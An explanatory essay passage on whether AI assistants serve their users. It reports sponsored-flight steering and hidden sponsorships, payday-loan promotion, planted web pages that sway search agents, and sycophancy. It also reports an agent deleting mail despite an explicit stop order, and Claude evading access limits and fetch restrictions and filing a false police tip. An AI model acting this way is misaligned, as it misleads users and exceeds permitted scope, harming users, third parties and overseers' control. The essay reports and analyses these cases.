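During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software, before and after doctors began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal that needs confirming, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

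A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found neither a significant gain nor a significant loss in either group between the first and last phases.

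The trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to roughly 23% is within the statistical uncertainty, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Most of the doctors had used the software for only about a hundred to a few hundred examinations, so years of use might have a different effect.

The risk may be greater for people who are still learning. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% for college students and 31% for high-school students, but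 hardly changed for ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate placement test, the gap in answering time also grew, but only when students worked unsupervised. This suggests the cause was AI use rather than better teaching or faster students.

They then looked at supervised test questions that the programme had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If half the answers had been right before, about 43% would be right afterwards. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help.

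The supervised result rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. The researchers also didn't observe anyone using a chatbot. But an earlier experiment they cite supports their explanation. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Those students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it.

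All of these studies measured how well people do a task alone, which isn't quite the same as how well they catch an assistant's mistakes. A student who never learned to set up a word problem will probably miss a wrong solution to one. However long a traveller has used an assistant, she can still check that her flight arrives before a recital starts, but judging whether the assistant chose well among thirty flights is more like the word problem. When skill does fade, checking also becomes less worthwhile. If a traveller catches half as many errors as before, the potential harm from an error must be twice as large to justify checking, so she checks fewer bookings and gets less practice.

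## Whose side the assistant is on

An assistant might choose a sponsored flight that gets the traveller home before the recital and passes all her checks. To judge that choice, she also needs to know whose interests the assistant was serving.

### Loyalty and three kinds of bias

An assistant is loyal if it acts for its user rather than for its provider, an advertiser or another party when their interests differ. A conflict of interest exists when someone with influence over the assistant would gain from a choice that is worse for the user. An assistant can have a conflict of interest and still be loyal. For example, a surgeon who is paid for each operation has a conflict of interest with every patient who may not need one, but she may still advise most of them against surgery.

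Users who call an assistant biased can mean different things. Suppose it proposes the same airline for nine trips out of ten. Its provider may be steering users to that airline to earn commissions on tickets. Or the airline may have filled the web with pages written to influence AI assistants, in which case an outside party is manipulating the assistant and the provider earns nothing. Or the model may have picked up an unintended preference for the airline in training just because the airline is famous.

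The traveller sees the same proposal in each case, but the remedies differ. Paying for a version without advertising might stop the provider from steering her, but it would do nothing about planted web pages or a habit the assistant learned in training.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Much of the evidence on steering comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions in its system prompt to prioritise three randomly chosen sponsoring airlines, favour them or guide customers towards them. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had two options at similar times of day. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. With these ranges, the sponsored flight cost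 about 2.25 times as much on average, though Wu and colleagues call it nearly twice as expensive. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight and named the airline. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, when it did, how often it described that flight more favourably and how often it failed to mention the sponsorship.

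| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Hid the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

The last three columns average the paper's detailed results over reasoning settings and types of customer. The paper's text gives lower figures for how often Claude brought up the sponsored flight, at 28% for poorer customers and 50% for well-off ones.

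Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least and almost never praised it, but when it mentioned the flight, it rarely disclosed that the airline was a sponsor. A plain mention with a visible price does little harm, because the customer can ignore it. Hiding the sponsorship matters more when the assistant also praises the flight, because customers would trust the praise less if they knew about the sponsorship.

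The researchers found no false statement about either flight. Newer models rarely hid the price, although Qwen 3 Next did so in 24% of cases. The much older GPT-3.5 hid it in 92%. A customer who checked every fact in the replies would usually have found nothing wrong.

The models also treated rich and poor customers differently. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers described as well-off, such as a neurosurgeon, and 48.6% of those described as poorer, such as a fast-food worker with an unpredictable schedule. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the flight to 74% of well-off customers, but the paper gives its rate for poorer customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another. Only the 0% fits the model's overall average of 37%.

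Letting a model reason before it answered widened this gap. The rate for well-off customers rose by 17.5 points, while the rate for poorer ones fell by 9 points, a drop within the margin of error.

A loyal assistant would recommend the cheaper flight to both customers. Losing $750 may matter less to a neurosurgeon, but she still gets nothing in return for it. The comparison is flawed, though, because the well-off customers were mostly flying to see friends, hear a concert or take a holiday, while the poorer ones were dealing with an urgent problem. The models may therefore have responded to the purpose of the trip as well as to wealth.

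When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still did so sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

In a third experiment, the system prompt instructed the models to promote sponsoring companies when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Some users wanted help with a mathematics problem, and the sponsors sold study aids. Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsor in 47% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. Other users were short of money for rent or for a brother's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while the other nine models in this test suggested them in at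 least 60%.

### How far the rates hold up

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The main result held. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models averaged 53%. A short request for a comparison table nearly removed the effect.

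All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off customers. Maier and colleagues also varied the customer wealth figure given to GPT-3.5, which separates the effect of wealth from that of the trip's purpose. Increasing wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while increasing the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7. Most of the increase with wealth came between $500, which wouldn't buy the sponsored ticket, and $5,000, which would. Between $5,000 and $200,000, the rate rose by only about 20 points.

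Individual rates held up less well. GPT-4o brought up the sponsored flight unasked in 79% of trials, close to its original average of 82%. GPT-3.5 did so in 11%, compared with 81% originally.

One close match that Maier and colleagues point to is weaker than it looks, because the two numbers seem to be on different scales. Both papers fitted a formula to GPT-3.5's choices, and its baseline was 0.86 in the original and 0.81 in the repeat. The original baselines seem to be probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers when it reasoned first, has a baseline of 0. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

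The rates also depend on which judge classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 1,000 replies. The models classified 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight, and between 5% and 34% as hiding the sponsorship. The last column of the table above is probably the least reliable because it relies on a single AI judge.

In the payday-loan test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures may be too high, because Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if it warned against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and put this error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as 10%. The promotion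 rate would still be very high after a correction of that size.

### The objection that the models only followed instructions

A critic could say that the models did what their instructions asked. Companies that build on a model need it to follow the system prompt, and few people think badly of a shop assistant for mentioning this week's promotion. In one version of the flight test, the researchers told the models to output only a flight suggestion, which left no room to mention the cheaper flight or the sponsorship. On this view, the experiments show what a provider could do, but they aren't evidence of how assistants in public use behave.

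Wu and colleagues reply that their prompts were suggestions, not orders, so the large differences between models reveal each model's default behaviour. The payday test supports them best, because its prompt asked for promotion only where it would benefit the user. It is hard to see how an expensive loan benefits someone who has just gambled away his savings, so Claude could refuse without disobeying its instructions.

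The objection does limit what the rates mean. They don't estimate how often a real travel site's assistant steers its customers, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. But this should give a user little reassurance, because one sentence in a system prompt she can't see was enough to make most of the models favour the more expensive flight. The model gives her only weak protection against the company that deploys it, and some models protect her less than others. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research with similar findings. AI agents are normally less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored", but this effect weakens when the system prompt names a booking platform as the party the agent works for.

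Steering can also change what people buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which conversational persuasion by an AI led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. It is less clear that the persuasion left them worse off, because when offered a dollar in place of the book, they weren't significantly less likely to keep the book than people who had used ordinary search.

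### Questions, tools and planted pages

An assistant can steer a person's choice through the questions it asks, even if it ranks the options fairly. Li calls this selective elicitation. Suppose headphones A score 9 out of 10 for sound and 4 for comfort, while headphones B score 4 for sound and 10 for comfort. Both score 6 for battery life. (The scores come from Li's example, but the label "sound" is added here.) A shopper who cares mainly about sound is better off with A, which is worth 0.76 to her on Li's scale, against 0.525 for B. But if the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more to her, she truthfully answers comfort, and a fair recommender with no other information picks B.

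Li tested this on 40 simulated shopping cases. One AI model asked a question, a simulated shopper answered it honestly, and a recommender chose a product without knowing who the sponsor was. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. This rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. The sponsored product was the wrong choice for the shopper in 24 cases, and the recommender still chose it in half of those after the slanted question. An AI judge examined 20 of the final recommendations and found them all consistent with what the shopper had said.

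A milder instruction that mentioned only the platform's benefit from the sale changed no choices. The shoppers were also artificial, and Li made up their preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but gives no evidence that real shopping assistants use it. A traveller can give an assistant less opportunity to use the method by stating what matters most to her, such as arriving by six, before the assistant asks anything.

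Steering by omission can begin in the tools that supply a model's information. Pouryousef and colleagues examined public servers that offer tools to assistants through the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026 they found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid where they led. Even when an ad is labeled, the label reaches the model as text, and the model may leave it out of its answer, whereas a person browsing the web would see it next to the ad. Such advertising is rare so far, although the count excluded servers that require a login. Where it occurs, an assistant could present a paid listing as an ordinary search result without the assistant's provider knowing about it or earning anything from it.

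Outsiders can also publish web pages designed to make an assistant endorse a product. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by placing such pages among the search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. On average, the models recommended the planted product in 13.4% of cases, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply once an assistant has found a planted page, and don't show how often it would find one.

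An assistant that resists manipulation can also reject good options, as the suspicious person in the calibration example did. In a smaller test on add-on software for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine product in 8 of 10 cases that involved no manipulation.

### Why assistants favour famous brands

An assistant can favour a well-known name even when nobody has paid or cheated to make it do so. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. An unbiased model would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 trials, which were run in English and Chinese. The result was the same for USB cables and batteries.

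The models strongly preferred famous brands, but a small advantage in rating or price could offset that preference. In head-to-head comparisons, they chose an invented brand about half the time once its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. When the invented brand was clearly better, they still chose the famous one less than 5% of the time. The three models differed a good deal. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose it only 22% of the time.

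This skew probably does a user little harm. If two creams are identical, she loses nothing by getting the famous one, and a known name is some evidence that the seller will still be there if she wants a refund. She might pay a few percent more than necessary, but the skew does more harm to little-known companies.

But when a model has little else to go on, authoritative-sounding claims also easily sway its choice. Chu and Hou left the products identical and added such claims, including made-up clinical evidence, to one invented brand's description. That brand then won 73.3% of the comparisons, as if its rating had been 0.17 stars higher. Warnings that stock was running out had much less effect, at 11.6%. When all nine invented brands made authoritative-sounding claims, the famous brand again won 93.8% of the time. A user who asks for the best moisturiser may therefore get a recommendation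 based on fame or bold claims rather than on evidence about the cream itself.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

Several of the largest assistants now carry advertising. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, November 2026) reports on a count of ads in AI Overviews, Google's conversational AI Mode and ChatGPT.

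In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and that it will not sell users' data to advertisers. The first ads appeared in the United States on February 9, and by August they had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Ads appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive plans have no ads, and people on the free plan can turn ads off in return for fewer messages.

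OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company separates ads from answers. A system separate from the chat model selects the ads and places them below the answer with a label. By default the chat model can't see them, and advertisers can't change what it writes. The current conversation helps determine which ad appears, and past chats and stored memories may too if the user has left personalisation on. In February, OpenAI wrote that it would put the most relevant ad first, but the help page now says that advertisers' bids also count. In October, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the ad formats are expanding too.

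OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bans ads in conversations about a real person's serious financial hardship, allows ads for personal loans only from approved lenders, and bans ads for debt settlement. If OpenAI enforces these rules, no ad should appear in a conversation like those in the payday-loan experiment. The rules apply to ads in ChatGPT, not to what another company's assistant recommends, even if that assistant runs on an OpenAI model.

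Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The only audit of real chatbot ads that Pouryousef and colleagues know of found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the text of its answers. The audit doesn't settle whether the answers themselves favour advertisers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users have no access to the training process, so they can't find out whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers. This isn't evidence that it has, and the company would lose a great deal of trust if it were found to have done so.

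Anthropic has refused advertising altogether. Its *Claude is a space to think* (February 4, 2026, according to VICE's *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free*) grants that advertising helps people discover products and pays for free services, but says that ads in conversations would conflict with the company's wish for Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". This removes one conflict of interest from Anthropic's own product, but it doesn't make every assistant that runs on Claude loyal. In the flight experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus, acting as the assistant for an imaginary travel site, recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time.

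### When paid placement is compatible with loyalty

OpenAI argues that advertising funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Without ads, they may have to use a weaker assistant. A labelled ad below an honest answer takes a moment of the user's attention and sometimes tells her about something useful. Ads might also offset the model's bias toward famous brands, because a new company can buy visibility it wouldn't otherwise get. The sponsored product may also be the right one, as it was in 16 of Li's 40 cases.

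This argument works only if payment has no effect on the answer, including the options the assistant considered and the questions it asked. The user also has to recognise the ad as an ad. Research that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that people often overlook ads within a chatbot's answer even when the answer discloses them, which favours OpenAI's separate placement over a disclosure in the text. People in distress need stronger protection than a label, because someone who needs money for insulin today can't shop around. Outsiders must also be able to check all this. OpenAI's published rules go a long way towards meeting the other conditions, but outsiders still can't check that payment doesn't affect the answers.

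Delegation makes paid placement harder to defend. An ad below an answer is meant for someone who will read both and choose. If the traveller has told her assistant to book the flight, she may see neither, and then an airline's payment can affect the outcome only by changing which flight the assistant picks.

A commission could still be harmless if every airline paid the same fee per booking, because the provider would then earn nothing extra by choosing one flight over another. If every airline paid the same percentage instead, the provider would earn more from expensive tickets. At 10%, the site in the flight experiment would earn about $135 on an average sponsored ticket and only $60 on the other airline's cheaper one. Even with a flat fee, the provider would still gain if a traveller flew instead of taking the train.

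## Serving what the user wants and staying within what was permitted

Even if no airline pays for placement and the traveller's assistant serves only her, it could misjudge what she wants and buy the wrong ticket, or buy the right one with money she never allowed it to spend.

### Instruction, intention and interest

Serving the traveller could mean serving any of four things. Her instruction is what she said, and her intention is what she meant by it. Her considered preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Her interest is what is good for her. Usually one flight satisfies all four, so the assistant doesn't need to distinguish between them.

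A user's instruction can differ from what she wants. Suppose a woman tells an assistant to "book the cheapest flight home on Saturday", and the cheapest one lands at 9:30 p.m., too late for her daughter's recital. An assistant that books it has done what she said, but anyone who knew about the recital would think she meant something else. Yet an assistant that departs from her words whenever it guesses she meant something else will sometimes be wrong. She may have already told her daughter that she can't come, and now just want to save money. Asking her takes ten seconds, so the assistant should ask unless it is nearly certain what she wants or a mistake would do little harm.

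She can also mean exactly what she says but not know a relevant fact. Suppose she picks the $260 flight that lands at 4:40 p.m. without noticing that she would have only 35 minutes to change planes, and that if she misses that connection, the next flight lands at eight. She would have paid $420 for the direct flight if she had known. A good assistant tells her about the connection before booking, then books whichever flight she chooses.

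The hardest conflict is between a person's considered preference and her interest. Suppose the traveller has just had an operation and her doctor has advised her not to fly for two weeks, but she has thought it over and decided that the recital is worth the risk. An assistant that falsely told her there were no seats left might protect her health, but it would have lied to her and taken a decision that was hers. Some philosophers would deny that her interest differs from her preference here, because they hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. Even those who disagree should doubt that an assistant working from one sentence and a few stored notes can tell what is good for her. It can serve her interest by giving her facts, but it has very little standing to overrule her once she has them. That is less clear for someone who can't think straight,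 such as a person in a manic episode who asks for ten first-class tickets.

### Which self gave the instruction

Milder versions of that case are common, because people want different things at different times. In *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling described a person as several selves who compete for control. One self hides the cigarettes so that another can't smoke them later.

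Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, applies this idea to AI agents. He imagines a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, approving nearly all of them. The agents obeyed, but they served the officer's immediate wish for an empty queue, perhaps at the expense of the officer's plans for the quarter. Most AI systems by default serve whoever is typing at that moment, according to a summary of the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

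Schrage proposes that people write a charter for their agent while they are thinking clearly. In his example, the charter requires the agent to flag any supplier's renewal that raises the price by more than 5%. At 11 p.m., the officer who made this rule tells the agent to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and raises it for a decision instead of complying or refusing. Schrage suggests a stronger device, Reflective Escrow, for the most consequential conflicts. The agent finishes the work but holds the result until the user submits a request that changes an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the measure of success, rather than just the wording.

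Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions, and it raises the question of why the earlier self should overrule the later one. Schrage answers that a charter has authority because its author wrote it after reflection and at some distance from temptation. This is reasonable for the tired officer, who learned nothing between morning and midnight. But suppose the traveller sets a $300 limit at home, then the airline cancels her flight on Friday night and the only one left costs $420. She now knows more than she did when she set the limit, and a strict charter would make her miss the recital. You can't tell from a log of broken rules whether a person has learned something or is worn out. Schrage concedes a similar point about the officer's record. Someone who changes one recommendation in seventeen is accepting 94% of them, which could reflect well-placed confidence or inattention.

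A traveller could get much of the benefit from a simple delay, such as a rule that any purchase over $500 after 10 p.m. waits until morning, though she would sometimes lose a fare by waiting.

### When pleasing the user harms her

The most direct way an assistant can favor what a user wants in the moment is to agree with whatever she says. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and confirm their views at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training can produce it unintentionally, because companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Unlike steering a user to benefit a sponsor, sycophancy can happen without a third party who profits from the bad advice.

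*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. The paper also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

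Some of these people may have been in the right, and for them refusing to apologise did no harm. But the experiments assigned people to the two versions at random, so both groups should have been in the right about equally often. The flattering version made people more confident that they were right without giving them better grounds for it. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and people who say they will apologise may not do it.

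If people like answers that mislead them, a company that tunes its assistant for user approval may make its advice worse while its ratings improve. A traveller who writes that 35 minutes is plenty for a connection will enjoy hearing that she is right, even if she then misses her flight.

### Project Deal

Sycophancy involves an assistant that tries too hard to please. People can also be content with an assistant that did a poor job for them, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests. Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. It ran the same market four times, so it could see how people would have done with a different assistant, which users never see.

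Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into a system prompt for their agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat system, without checking back with the people they represented.

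Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or that only one of the all-Opus markets would count. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

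Opus did better on most objective measures. The table's last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
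| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average sale price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so a gap of about $2.50 per sale is considerable. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

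The people these agents represented hardly noticed the difference. They scored each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where a score at either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents produced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

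Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The ranking is weak evidence for this because it covers only 28 people. Even if seven in ten people preferred what Opus got them, a group this small would show a significant difference only about half the time. The ranking may also reflect what people wanted, since they saw all four bundles first and someone may reasonably prefer a lamp she likes to a few extra dollars. One participant, Mark, told his agent that he wanted his colleagues to find him nice and not a haggler, so a low price may have been what he asked for. Preferences don't explain the fairness ratings as easily, but if the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, complaints from the two sides would cancel out in the average.

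People's instructions about bargaining had little effect. Those who told their agents to be aggressive sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the advantage disappeared once Anthropic took this into account. Buyers who gave such instructions paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style, as one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found a larger effect from instructions. People also chose their own instructions, so this comparison isn't a true experiment, unlike the one between the two models. Still, these results don't support the idea that a user can make up for a weak assistant by telling it to drive a hard bargain.

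One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had matched his taste exactly and stayed within his instructions, but he presumably didn't want two, and a ten-minute interview hadn't established what he already owned. His case also shows that a person can like a purchase without being well served by it.

The study has other limits. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were spending money it had given them. Nobody was trying to cheat them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and three of the four markets were simulations in which no goods changed hands. The company also sells models, so it benefits from the finding that better models get better deals. Asked whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes.

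Regardless of these numbers, satisfaction is still poor evidence that an assistant served its user well. The user judges the deal she got, but how well she was served depends on what other deals she could have got. The owner of the bicycle could be happy with $38 if he never heard about the $65. The traveller's five-star rating is good evidence about what she experienced, such as the legroom, but not about a cheaper flight she never saw.

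### Scope, reversibility and approval

A good result doesn't show that the assistant was allowed to produce it. If a traveller asks only for suggestions and the assistant charges a ticket to her card, she has reason to complain even if it is the best ticket available.

Scope is what the user has permitted the assistant to do, including which accounts it may use, how much it may spend and how long the permission lasts. It is narrower than access. Someone who connects her mailbox so that the assistant can find a booking reference has given it the technical means to delete her mail, but not permission. Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how much money or effort that would take. Approval is the user's consent to one particular action before it happens.

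The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for approval. When booking the flight, the assistant can search as often as it likes, because a search changes nothing. A free hold on a seat expires by itself. A refundable ticket takes some trouble to undo, and cancelling a non-refundable one loses its full price. An email telling the teacher that the traveller will be late is free to send but can't be taken back, so a spending limit misses some of the actions that matter most.

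### An inbox and its owner's instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of messages anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot of the exchange.

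At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Her explanation is that the inbox was too big. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task exceeds the limit, the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The shorter version left out her instruction.

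Her instruction was clear and matched her intention, so the agent hadn't misread her wishes as it might misread "the cheapest flight". The weakness was that the limit on its authority existed only as a sentence in the model's input, while the software still let it delete mail. If the connection to her mailbox had allowed reading and labelling but not deleting, the same lapse would have led to bad suggestions at worst.

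Yue had also been careful to try the agent on a small test inbox first, where it worked well for some time. But that inbox never triggered compaction, so the test couldn't reveal the fault. Many mail services keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so some of the damage may have been reversible.

This is one incident, and the diagnosis is the owner's. It shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often.

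### Real websites in October 2026

Unlike Yue's agent, which lost a limit, some assistants get around limits they still have. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour found in the company's tests and its own use of Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States.

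The best-known case took place on July 18. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026).

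Taken literally, the task permitted this, since filling in a form is an example of what people do on such a page. Nobody who gave that task to a human assistant would expect a false statement to the police. In a separate case that Anderson mentions, a model submitted forms to a government website despite an explicit requirement to stop before doing so.

The workarounds may matter most to ordinary users. An assistant that treats a restriction as just another obstacle will often look resourceful. If the traveller's assistant runs into United's ban on AI agents, she probably wants it to stop and tell her. If it disguised itself as a human customer instead, it might get the ticket but leave her to explain to the airline. In the Philadelphia case too, the harm fell on people who had never used the assistant.

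Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They come from its tests and internal use, and the company didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request. A list of incidents also can't show how often an assistant exceeds its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in August 2026 that agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, or about 16%. Researchers often choose test cases to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

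Anthropic responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Although the company can retrain the model, it chose, at least for now, a barrier that works whatever the model does.

### Why asking at every step fails

Many assistants instead protect the user by asking for her approval before each action. This keeps her in charge only if she reads what she approves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to these requests.

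The best measurements come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, approve 97% of its requests for permission. This alone proves little, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

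These testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than people are with their own files. The data also support a product Anthropic was promoting, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers' catch rate would have to be several times higher for step-by-step approval to be a good safeguard, and it declined over a session, as one would expect if the requests tire people.

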